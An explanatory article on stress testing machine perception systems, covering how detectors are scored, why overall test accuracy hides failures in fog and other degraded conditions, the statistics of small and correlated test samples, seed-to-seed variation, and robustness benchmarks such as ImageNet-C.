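# Stress testing machine perception: when test accuracy is not enough for safety

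## What stress testing of machine perception is

Stress testing of machine perception measures how well a learned system detects what is around it when conditions such as fog, glare, darkness, dirt on a lens or a failing sensor degrade its input. Developers train perception software of this kind on data instead of writing its rules by hand. It uses signals from cameras, lidar (ranging by laser), radar or other sensors to identify what is there, such as a pedestrian ahead, a runway or a lesion in a scan. Developers nearly always score such software on ordinary data, and stress tests add a separate measurement for each degraded condition. The need for these tests is clearest on the road, where US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver assistance over crashes in poor visibility.

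### How developers train and score a detector

To build a model that detects pedestrians from a car's camera, developers collect images, and people draw a labelled box around every pedestrian in them. Most of the images go into training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes resemble the human ones. A smaller part, the validation set, helps the developers choose between versions of the model. The developers hold out another part, the test set, and use it only to score the finished model. Scoring a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data is nominal testing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about average performance, which covers only future data from that same source.

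A detector's raw output is messier than a list of pedestrians. As Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, a detector can produce thousands of boxes for one image, many of them overlapping, each with a score for how likely it is to hold an object. Software removes the duplicates, then drops every box that scores below a threshold. To grade what remains, an evaluator compares it with the human boxes by "intersection over union", the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A value above 0.5 usually counts as a match. Three rates follow from the matches:

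- miss rate = people missed ÷ all people present (recall is one minus this)
- precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes the detector reported
- false alarm rate = wrong boxes ÷ number of images

Strictly, accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which suits a model that gives one answer per image, such as "lesion" or "no lesion". *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) notes that accuracy is uninformative for a detector, because nobody labels the parts of an image where there is nothing to find, so correct rejections can't be counted. People also use "test accuracy" loosely to mean whatever score a model gets on its test set.

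Lowering the confidence threshold lets more boxes through, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Average precision summarizes this trade-off. The evaluator ranks all boxes by confidence, plots precision against recall while moving down the list, and takes the area under the curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of those areas over all object classes. It therefore combines results from many thresholds, while a car on the road uses only one. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that most research on detection in bad weather reports mAP rather than the result at a stated threshold.

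### The same detector in fog

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They tested the detectors on other clear images from BDD100K and on bad-weather images from a different collection, ACDC. The table gives the results for one of the five, the widely used Faster R-CNN. The counts of missed people and false alarms are calculated from the published recall and precision.

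| | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,563 | 490 |
| People present | 4,242 | 238 |
| People missed | 1,730 | 112 |
| Miss rate, people | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| False "person" boxes per image | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average precision, people | 0.495 | 0.448 |
| Mean average precision, four classes | 0.559 | 0.600 |

The clear-day figures come from a nominal test and the fog figures from a stress test, which measures performance under a named degraded condition and is reported separately from the nominal score. Fog is the stressor, the condition that degrades the input. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives later.

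The detector missed a larger share of people in fog, yet its overall score went up. That score covers cars, buses, trucks and people, and the detector scored better on buses and trucks in the fog images, which contain only 23 buses. Mahin and colleagues count any improvement as a loss of zero, so they report a 0.00% drop for this detector in fog, and a reader who saw only that figure would think fog was harmless.

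The figures for people do not prove the opposite either. The fog images contain 238 people, so the sampling error on the miss rate is about six percentage points in each direction, as large as the gap. The foggy images also contain fewer people, 0.5 each on average compared with 1.2 in the clear ones, and emptier streets may well explain why false alarms fell. None of these figures measures the performance of a car on sale.

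D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" for a wider range of evaluations, including one that would fix part of the problem with this comparison. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester changes one thing about an input, here by adding artificial fog to a clear image, and compares the model's outputs for the two versions. The streets and pedestrians stay the same, so only the fog can explain a difference in output, but artificial fog may differ from real fog.

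### Operating domain and severity

Whether the fog result matters depends on whether the car is meant to drive in fog. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which standards call the "operational design domain", or ODD. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published a scheme for describing it in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), and ISO published a newer international specification in *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). BSI treats defining the ODD as one step towards a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

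One of BSI's examples is a trial of automated vehicles in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The trial's domain allowed rain up to 10 millimetres per hour, wind up to 15 metres per second, light or moderate snow, and both day and night. The list doesn't mention fog, so a tester would have to ask whether the domain includes it.

Limits like these need a measure of severity, meaning how strong a stressor is. BSI measures rain in millimetres per hour and light in lux, with day above 2,000 lux and night below 1 lux. For fog it recommends the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. If that range is *V* metres, the share of light left after *x* metres is 0.05 to the power *x*/*V*. In fog with a range of 100 metres, about 22% of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away reaches the camera directly. In fog with a range of 50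 metres, only 5% does.

Much research uses a looser scale than physical units. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, strengthened each artificial distortion until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Level three of their fog doesn't correspond to a specific visibility in metres, so testers cannot compare it with the limits of an operating domain. Physical measurements can also mislead, because artificial rain on a test track varies from place to place. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a reading at one fixed point cannot describe the rain a sensor encounters along its whole path.

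### Three groups of stressors

Environmental stressors lie between the sensor and the object, or in the light that falls on both: fog, rain, snow, low sun, night.

Some stressors arise in the sensor itself and degrade its signal in any weather. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) lists failures including blur, dead pixels, banding and lenses broken by gravel from other cars' tyres. Dirt on the outside of the lens can be wiped off, but removing it from the inside may take a specialist. Sensor stressors also include miscalibration, where the camera no longer points in the direction set in the software, and dropout, where frames or a whole sensor's data stop arriving.

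Scene stressors concern the object itself, such as a pedestrian who is half hidden by a parked van or who looks unlike those in the training data. EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian detection benchmark run by TU Delft, scores partly hidden people separately. The leading method in its main ranking has an average miss rate of about 4% on the standard selection of pedestrians and about 22% on the partly hidden ones. By default, the benchmark excludes people who are sitting or lying down, so a good result is no evidence that a detector would find somebody who has fallen in the road.

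The three groups overlap: rain, for example, both dims the view and leaves drops on the lens. It is still useful to separate the groups because different standards cover them. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that perform too poorly even though they have no fault, such as a working camera in fog. The ISO 26262 series covers electronic faults, such as a broken image sensor. CV-HAZOP, a published checklist of hazards for computer vision, provides a more detailed list.

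### Practices that resemble stress testing

A stress tester picks a condition that arises without anyone's intent and measures how much it degrades perception, whereas an attacker looks for the input that does the most harm, such as a pattern of stickers that makes a detector misread a stop sign. ISO assigns attacks to a separate security standard, while *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), from the engineers' association IEEE, covers both. In its simulator experiments, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the label "adversarial" for both a stop sign partly covered by a tree in extreme weather and an altered stop sign in clear weather. The tree is a stressor, but the altered sign could be either a stressor or an attack, depending on how the tester chose the alteration. The result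 applies to ordinary driving if the alteration copies the fading and graffiti on real signs, and to attacks if it came from a search for the worst possible pattern.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, a monitor checks the current image while the system is running and raises a warning if the image is unlike the training data. This is one way to build degradation detection, in which a system detects that its perception has become unreliable so that it can switch to a fallback such as slowing down or stopping. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes "perception reliability tests", one of which counts the distinctive points in a camera image and finds few when the robot faces a blank surface. Despite its name, this test is a monitor. An engineer could stress test it by parking the robot in front of twenty blank walls and recording how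 often the check fires.

A perception stress test makes a system's input worse, whereas the stress test most software engineers know is a load test, which sends a server more and more requests until it slows down or crashes. Both kinds of test can reveal timing failures. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, report autonomous systems that ran out of memory on large arrays and systems that failed to reject stale data. If a crowded crossing slows a detector by half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres in that time, so every bounding box is out of date even though every image was sharp. This case belongs in both load testing and perception testing, and it is safer for both groups of testers to cover it than for each to leave it to the other.

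Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no input change below a stated size alters the output, for instance that no shift in pixel brightness of up to 1% makes a detector miss a pedestrian. A successful proof covers every image within that limit, which testing cannot do. But dense fog changes an image far more than such limits allow. Stress tests sample these larger changes and prove nothing about the images they leave out. The runway work of Zouzou and colleagues falls between the two approaches. They use conformal prediction, which uses calibration images to widen each predicted box until it encloses the true runway with a chosen probability. This guarantee is a theorem, but it assumes that the images in use come from the same source as the calibration images, so it no longer holds if the system is calibrated on clear approaches and used in fog. Counting how often the widened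 boxes still enclose the runway in fog would be a stress test.

### Other names, and where the idea comes from

Evidence on stress testing is published under several names. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it "robustness testing", as IEEE does. Computer vision researchers use "corruption benchmarks", after collections such as ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage added. Medical researchers call testing a model on data from new sites or devices "external validation", a term D'Amour and Heller (2021) connect with stress tests in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*.

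Car safety engineers evaluate "triggering conditions", as in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2021). That term is narrower than "stressor". The industry body ASAM defines a triggering condition in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* as a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction that may lead to a hazardous event. Fog that makes a detector miss a few distant cars is a stressor, and it becomes a triggering condition when it causes the car to fail to brake.

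Stress testing is older than machine learning. Makers of electronic equipment have long heated, frozen, shaken and soaked their products to learn when they stop working. Software engineers adapted the approach by feeding programs invalid values, such as "not a number" where a number should be. Koopman and Wagner describe how such tests crashed commercial desktop operating systems, and how a project at Carnegie Mellon University then applied them to robots, using inputs that included corrupted lidar data. Part of their argument is that road testing would take too many miles. New York's taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles, so a developer would need about 401 million test miles without one to show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was at least as safe. In their experience, deliberately injecting faults commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed.

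Applying this to perception required a different way to detect failures. An invalid number may crash a program, which everybody notices. A hazy photograph is valid input, so the detector returns boxes as usual even when it misses a pedestrian, and only comparing its output with human labels reveals the error. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (2018), by Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues including Koopman and Wagner, made that comparison for several person detectors under blur, haze and other distortions. In some cases, performance collapsed after changes that a human viewer could barely see.

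## What accuracy on a test set does and does not show

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 10,000 held-out images, each with one person in it, and misses 219 people. Its miss rate is 2.19%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9% to 2.5%. If the developers repeated the test many times with 10,000 new images each time and calculated an interval for each test, about 95% of the intervals would contain the detector's true average miss rate. Developers can calculate this interval from one test without understanding how the detector works.

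The guarantee holds only if the images are independent draws from one source, and it covers only further images from that source. The developers also must not have used the test set to choose the model, because picking the model that scores best on it inflates the score. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting values and the order of the images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores were mostly due to chance.

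Even when the developers keep to these terms, the score is an average. The US National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings* reports that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while people who build safety-critical systems worry about the worst case.

### How an average hides fog

An overall miss rate is a weighted sum over conditions:

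overall miss rate = Σ (share of people who appear in condition *c*) × (miss rate in condition *c*)

If 0.5% of the 10,000 images show fog, and the detector misses 40% of people in fog and 2% elsewhere, its overall miss rate is 0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.19%. The foggy images account for 20 of the 219 misses, or about 9%. If fog had no effect on the detector, the overall miss rate would be 2.00%, which is inside the confidence interval above. The overall miss rate therefore can't distinguish a detector that misses 40% of people in fog from one that fog doesn't affect.

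Now the developers retrain the detector. Its miss rate falls slightly in clear weather, to 1.9%, and rises sharply in fog, to 60%, but its overall miss rate is still 2.19%. A team that tunes its model for the overall miss rate gains as much from cutting the clear-weather rate by 0.1 percentage points as from halving the rate in fog, and the clear-weather cut is probably easier.

The shares in the example must be shares of people, because a miss rate is the fraction of people missed. If foggy streets had as few people as those in the images Mahin and colleagues used, only 0.2% of the people in the example would be in fog. The overall miss rate would then be 2.08%, making the failure in fog even harder to see.

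The shares also describe the test set, and a car may meet a different mix of conditions. On a route with fog a tenth of the time, the same detector would miss 5.8% of people. Anyone can redo the sum for any route from the miss rates for each condition, but not from the 2.19% figure alone.

### What fifty foggy images can show

Reporting the miss rate in fog separately keeps the other images from diluting it, but only 50 of the 10,000 images have fog. That is enough to find a gross failure. With 20 misses in 50 images, the 95% interval for the miss rate in fog runs from about 28% to 54%, far above the 2% elsewhere.

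Fifty images are much weaker evidence that a detector works well. If *p* is the true miss rate, the chance of seeing no miss in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector misses no one in 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 5.8%, so it could still miss about one person in 17. Statisticians approximate this bound as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who warned against treating a technique as safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

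To show a miss rate below 0.1% in fog, a tester needs 2,995 foggy images without a miss. An ordinary test set with fog in 0.5% of its images would need about 600,000 images to include that many. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4,740 foggy images.

The 401 million test miles that Koopman and Wagner calculated come from the same formula. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic applied it to camera images in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021). They used German road deaths and some assumptions they call ad hoc, including that people will expect a machine to be at least ten times safer than a human driver. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion labelled frames, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

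If a car has two redundant networks that fail independently, and it is in danger only when both fail, each network has to meet only the square root of the target failure rate, which takes far less data to show. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks separately on simple image-classification tasks, even the most dissimilar networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.6.

People also tend to misread "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that the system meets its target. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated how wrong this can be in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*. If only 20% of the systems that reach the test meet the target, and the test passes half of those, then roughly 30% of the systems that pass miss the target. The figure depends on the share of candidates that meet the target, which nobody knows exactly.

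### Why successive video frames are not independent trials

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent, but fifty foggy images rarely come from fifty different mornings. A camera that records 20 frames per second collects fifty images in two and a half seconds, all showing the same pedestrian in the same coat in nearly the same place. If the detector misses that person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

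Berk and colleagues distinguish two causes of this. A low sun, a strong gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can disturb a sensor for a few seconds and produce a run of errors. Weather conditions also change over minutes or hours, which changes the error rate itself. The formula above assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and neither assumption holds for a moving car.

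A standard correction divides the number of images by the "design effect", which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses for tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of images from each drive and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a drive. Suppose the 50 foggy images come from five drives, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the 50 images give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no misses rises from 5.8% to about 28%. A test with no misses also gives no information about *ρ*, so the tester has to estimate it from other recordings.

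*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a similar approximation for continuous video, in which *k* frames count as about *k*/(2*τ*) independent ones. The correlation time *τ* is the number of frames over which the correlation between results falls to about a third. If that takes two seconds, or 40 frames, then 3,000 frames of fog count as about 37 trials. If a tester sees no miss in those two and a half minutes of video, the recording supports an upper bound of about 8% on the miss rate, not the 0.1% the tester might infer by treating every frame as independent.

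Researchers have also found this effect outside driving. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous rip currents, treats its 71 test videos as the real sample size because models tend to succeed or fail on whole videos. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly draws 71 videos at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score each time. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did the same with 27,000 trials from 704 videos and obtained intervals up to 2.12 times as wide as those that treat every trial as independent. At that width, the 27,000 trials carry as much information as about 6,000 independent ones. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) grouped 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences for the same reason.

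*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who is unsure whether trials are independent. In some scenarios, the assessor is less confident after a run with no failures than after a run with a few. A likely reason is that scattered failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas a clean run could mean that the system hasn't yet met the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

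### Which misses do harm

A miss rate counts every missed person equally, but the harm from a miss depends partly on the car's speed and its distance from the person. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and about 69 metres from 100. If the detector misses a pedestrian 60 metres away, the slower car still has almost three seconds in which a later detection would let it stop, but the faster car is already too close to stop in time. Fog hides distant people first, so it adds misses at the distances where a fast car most needs detections.

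The pattern of misses over time also matters. Suppose detector A misses every pedestrian in one frame out of 50, at random, while detector B detects 49 pedestrians in every frame and never detects the fiftieth. Both have a miss rate of 2%, but a car that relies on detector B may hit the fiftieth pedestrian. Detector A is probably harmless because, as Berk and colleagues explain, driver assistance systems react only to information that stays consistent over several measurement cycles, and an error in one cycle typically has no dangerous effect.

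For this reason, *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, defines its hazards as sequences of errors. The component produces errors one frame at a time, so the safety case needs an explicit expression that links the error rate per frame to the probability of a dangerous sequence. That probability depends heavily on whether errors in different frames are independent. If a detector misses 40% of people in fog, the chance of ten misses in a row is about 1 in 9,500 when the misses are independent, but 40% when whatever hides the person persists for all ten frames.

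Whether errors count as independent or dependent is partly a matter of judgement. *The missing link* treats position errors from rain or snow as independent of each other, and errors from an oncoming car's reflective surface as dependent because the surface stays the same. Berk and colleagues list strong gusts of rain among the causes of dependent errors. Both can be right, because single drops come and go between frames while a gust lasts for seconds.

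*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) divides the approach to an obstacle into distance intervals and estimates the detection rate in each, with a cautious one-sided bound. One correct detection during the approach may be enough if it comes early enough. A score on still images does not measure timing, but *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* points out that bad weather and hidden objects can delay detection as well as cause errors.

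Overall accuracy can also hide failures concentrated in one group of people, just as it can hide failures in fog. Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer at the testing company UL, observes that an accuracy of 95% for pedestrians combines people of every gender and style of clothing. The missed 5% could be one person in 20 from every group, or half of all children if children make up a tenth of the people in the images.

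### Models with the same score that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues found a problem that remains even if the test set is large and the weights are right. They call a training pipeline (the full procedure that produces and validates a model) underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. Suppose a classifier can recognise an animal by its fur or by its outline. Ordinary test images show both, so models that rely on either do equally well. Blur hides the texture of the fur, so only models that learned outlines work on blurred images. Nothing in the training or the ordinary test favoured outlines, so the developers may get either kind of model by chance.

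The published version of the paper distinguishes underspecification from a structural mismatch between training data and use. If the training data include no examples of fog, every model from the pipeline may perform poorly in fog. With underspecification, some models from the pipeline may perform well in use while others fail, and the held-out score doesn't show which.

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs and changed only the random seed. They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, and varied the seed only in the last stage of training. They then tested all the models on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, strongly corrupted ones from ImageNet-C, and photographs from ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places.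 The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across seeds in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 seeds | BiT, 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
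| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The drop in average accuracy affects all seeds. Underspecification shows in the differences between seeds, given in brackets. The ResNet-50 models differed 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. The size of the test set doesn't explain this, because each test has 50,000 images and sampling noise would be about 0.2 points. The seed made little difference for brightness and ObjectNet. D'Amour and Heller stress that a model that did well on one corruption didn't necessarily do well on another, so a good result under blur can't replace a test in low contrast.

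The medical experiment tested a change closer to one a hospital might make. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models, again with different seeds, to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The models varied more on the new camera than on the familiar ones. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 test examples, compared with 3,712 from the others, and results from smaller samples vary more. After they allowed for this, the models still varied more on the new camera, with a z-score of 2.47, which chance alone would produce about once in a hundred tests. With only ten models and one new camera, this is weaker evidence than the ImageNet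 result. In a companion experiment on photographs of skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy for particular skin types varied.

D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three kinds, according to what the tester changes:

- A stratified test keeps the ordinary test data and reports the score for each subgroup, as with skin types.
- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data, such as images from the new camera or the pixelated photographs.
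- A contrastive test compares paired inputs, such as the same street with and without artificial fog.

A stratified test needs no new data but can reveal only weaknesses on inputs that the test set already contains. A shifted test can reveal others, but a drop in accuracy may have several causes. For example, foggy images may also come from another city. A contrastive test avoids this ambiguity.

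Jordan's work both limits and supports the finding. Jordan estimated how much 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet truly differed in accuracy, after subtracting the noise from a finite test set. On ordinary ImageNet the standard deviation was only 0.034 points, so the seed hardly matters for ordinary data. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, it was 0.257 points, over seven times as much but still far below the 2.4 points for pixelated images. The seed's effect therefore depends heavily on the type of shift. Jordan does not explain why the differences appear under shift.

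*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) found a similar pattern in speech recognition. Six seeds differed by 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on familiar recordings and by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The best seed on the familiar recordings was the worst on the others. With six seeds, that reversal would happen by chance one time in six, but the difference in spread is hard to attribute to chance. The seed can also affect how much formal verification can prove. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% in certified robustness across ten seeds.

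Across different model designs, higher accuracy on ordinary test data often goes with higher accuracy on shifted data, but developers can't use that trend to rank models whose ordinary scores are equal. A stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. If developers retrain the model, even with the same code and data, they need to run the stress tests again.

### What a larger or stratified test set would cure

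A larger test set narrows the confidence interval and adds foggy images in the same proportion, but it doesn't change what the average measures. With a hundred million images, the detector in the fog example would still score 2.19%.

Size may not even settle which of two models is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variation between seeds to the usual formula for comparing two medical imaging models:

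variance of the difference = sampling variance + *δ*A² + *δ*B²

The sampling variance shrinks as the test set grows, but the terms for *δ*, each model's standard deviation between seeds, do not. If *δ* is one percentage point for both models, the standard error never falls below 1.4 points, so a one-point lead remains unconvincing however many images the testers add. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary data. Sanchez and colleagues took their *δ* from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 cases, and Jordan's results suggest that much of the variation on such small sets is noise that would disappear with more cases. Sanchez and colleagues also expect *δ* to fall on larger sets, but warn that it may stay substantial within subgroups.

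A stratified test set can show more than overall accuracy. If testers label the images by weather and collect extra foggy ones from many separate drives, they have enough images to measure accuracy in fog and can report it separately from the overall average. This is in effect a stress test for real fog. Sorting by distance and type of pedestrian would also show which misses are dangerous. However, the number of trials needed grows quickly. Five stressors at five severities and four distances make 100 combinations, and showing a miss rate below 0.1% in each would take about 300,000 independent trials in total, without a failure.

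Sorting also works only for conditions that somebody thought to label. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) examines a collection of railway images for a model that marks the track. The images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy, and no test image showed fog. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog to the test images, the average overlap between the model's regions and the human labels fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. In a second case, synthetic snow raised a stop-sign recogniser's miss rate from 3.33% to 32.6%. Real fog and snow might have larger or smaller effects. Sahu and Carlan also note that a single image counts as covering a combination, so a test set with high coverage can still have too few images of some combinations to measure accuracy reliably.

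A nominal test set, however large, can't include conditions that did not exist when the developers collected the data. A hospital may buy a camera released a year after data collection, and a car's camera lens may have five winters of scratches when the car needs to detect a child in the road.

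## How far performance falls in degraded conditions

In published tests, the share of its accuracy that a model loses ranges from none to most, and depends at least as much on the type of degradation as on the model. In one set of simulated street scenes, fog and rain each reduced the quality of a model's output by more than 40%, while a sunset didn't reduce it. Models that do well on ordinary images usually do well on degraded ones too, which is the best argument against testing the two separately. But that trend doesn't show how large the loss will be, and it doesn't hold for some kinds of image noise or for a well-known test of cancer detection.

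### ImageNet-C

Most later work copies or extends a test from 2019. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation photographs of ImageNet, which a model must sort into 1,000 classes, and ran them through 15 programs that imitate common damage:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
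- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 programs has five levels of strength, which gives 75 damaged versions of every photograph. The fog program generates a different cloud for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train models on these corruptions, because doing so would make the models look more robust than they are.

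The mean corruption error, or mCE, summarizes a model's errors on the damaged images as a percentage of the errors made by AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, 45% fewer than AlexNet, which misclassifies 43.5%. On damaged images, ResNet-50 makes only about 23% fewer errors, since its mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's, is 76.7. The gain also varies by type of damage, from 43% fewer errors when brightness changes to 34% fewer in fog and 11% fewer behind frosted glass.

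Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much accuracy each model loses between clean and damaged images. ResNet-50 loses about 105% as much as AlexNet. They concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two, and that newer networks did better on damaged images mostly because they did better on all images. DenseNet-121 was one exception. It makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4), so a developer who chose between them by accuracy on clean images would have picked the less robust model.

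ImageNet-P, a second test from the same work, measures whether a model's answers stay the same as an image changes slightly from frame to frame. As the image's scale gradually changed, ResNet-18 gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Driver assistance systems ignore inconsistent detections, so unstable answers like these could cause them to miss an object.

### Recent vision models

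The best models now do far better. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces an image model with seven billion parameters that learned from photographs without labels, and compares it with other large models. The developers kept each model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. The table also includes ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary ImageNet | mCE, ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
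|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 76.7 |

DINOv3 makes about half as many errors as ResNet-50 on ordinary images, and its mean corruption error (mCE) is about three quarters lower. Robustness has therefore improved faster than accuracy on ordinary images, unlike in the years that Hendrycks and Dietterich studied. The newer models process larger images, which may explain part of the gain. Their huge training sets probably also include many blurred, dark and foggy photographs, so these conditions would differ less from their training data than from ResNet-50's.

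Among the six large models, nominal accuracy predicts robustness poorly. DINOv3 and EVA-CLIP differ by half a percentage point on ordinary images, but EVA-CLIP's mCE is 68% higher. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 1.8 points on ordinary images, but its mCE is about a quarter higher.

An average over corruptions, like an average over weather, can hide a failure. *Later Is Better* (2026) reports results by corruption type on a successor to ImageNet-C that uses ten corruptions not in the original. The model is a small classifier that merges or drops parts of the image to save computing time. At level five, the strongest, it classifies 69.4% of images correctly under one kind of noise but only 18.7% under a corruption called "inverse sparkles".

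A model that does better than another on mildly damaged images can do worse on severely damaged ones, so testing only mild damage can lead to choosing the wrong model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports scores for many models at each of ImageNet-C's five severity levels. Lower scores are better, and they rise with severity, from 16.4 at level one to 65.4 at level five for ResNet-50. ViT-B-16, a mid-sized vision transformer, beats OpenAI's larger CLIP model at level one (7.1 against 8.7) but does worse at level five (50.1 against 45.5).

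Some object detection results show no loss. A detector built on *DINOv3* has a mean average precision of 65.6 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same object classes with heavy occlusion, cluttered backgrounds and varied lighting. The other leading detectors in the comparison lose less than two points. However, COCO-O uses different photographs, so easier scenes may offset the harder conditions. The same doubt applies to the real fog images that Mahin and colleagues used.

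### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about an image. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered images in 133 ways and tested 11 such models, nine of them in the main comparison. On 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench test, the nine models were 85.3% to 90.7% accurate with clean images. Under the alteration that reduced its accuracy most, each model fell by 26.3 to 33.9 percentage points.

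Those losses are larger than they look because the models still answer about 38% to 45% of the questions correctly without the image, by guessing or from general knowledge. The worst alteration therefore removes 55% to 76% of the accuracy gained from the image.

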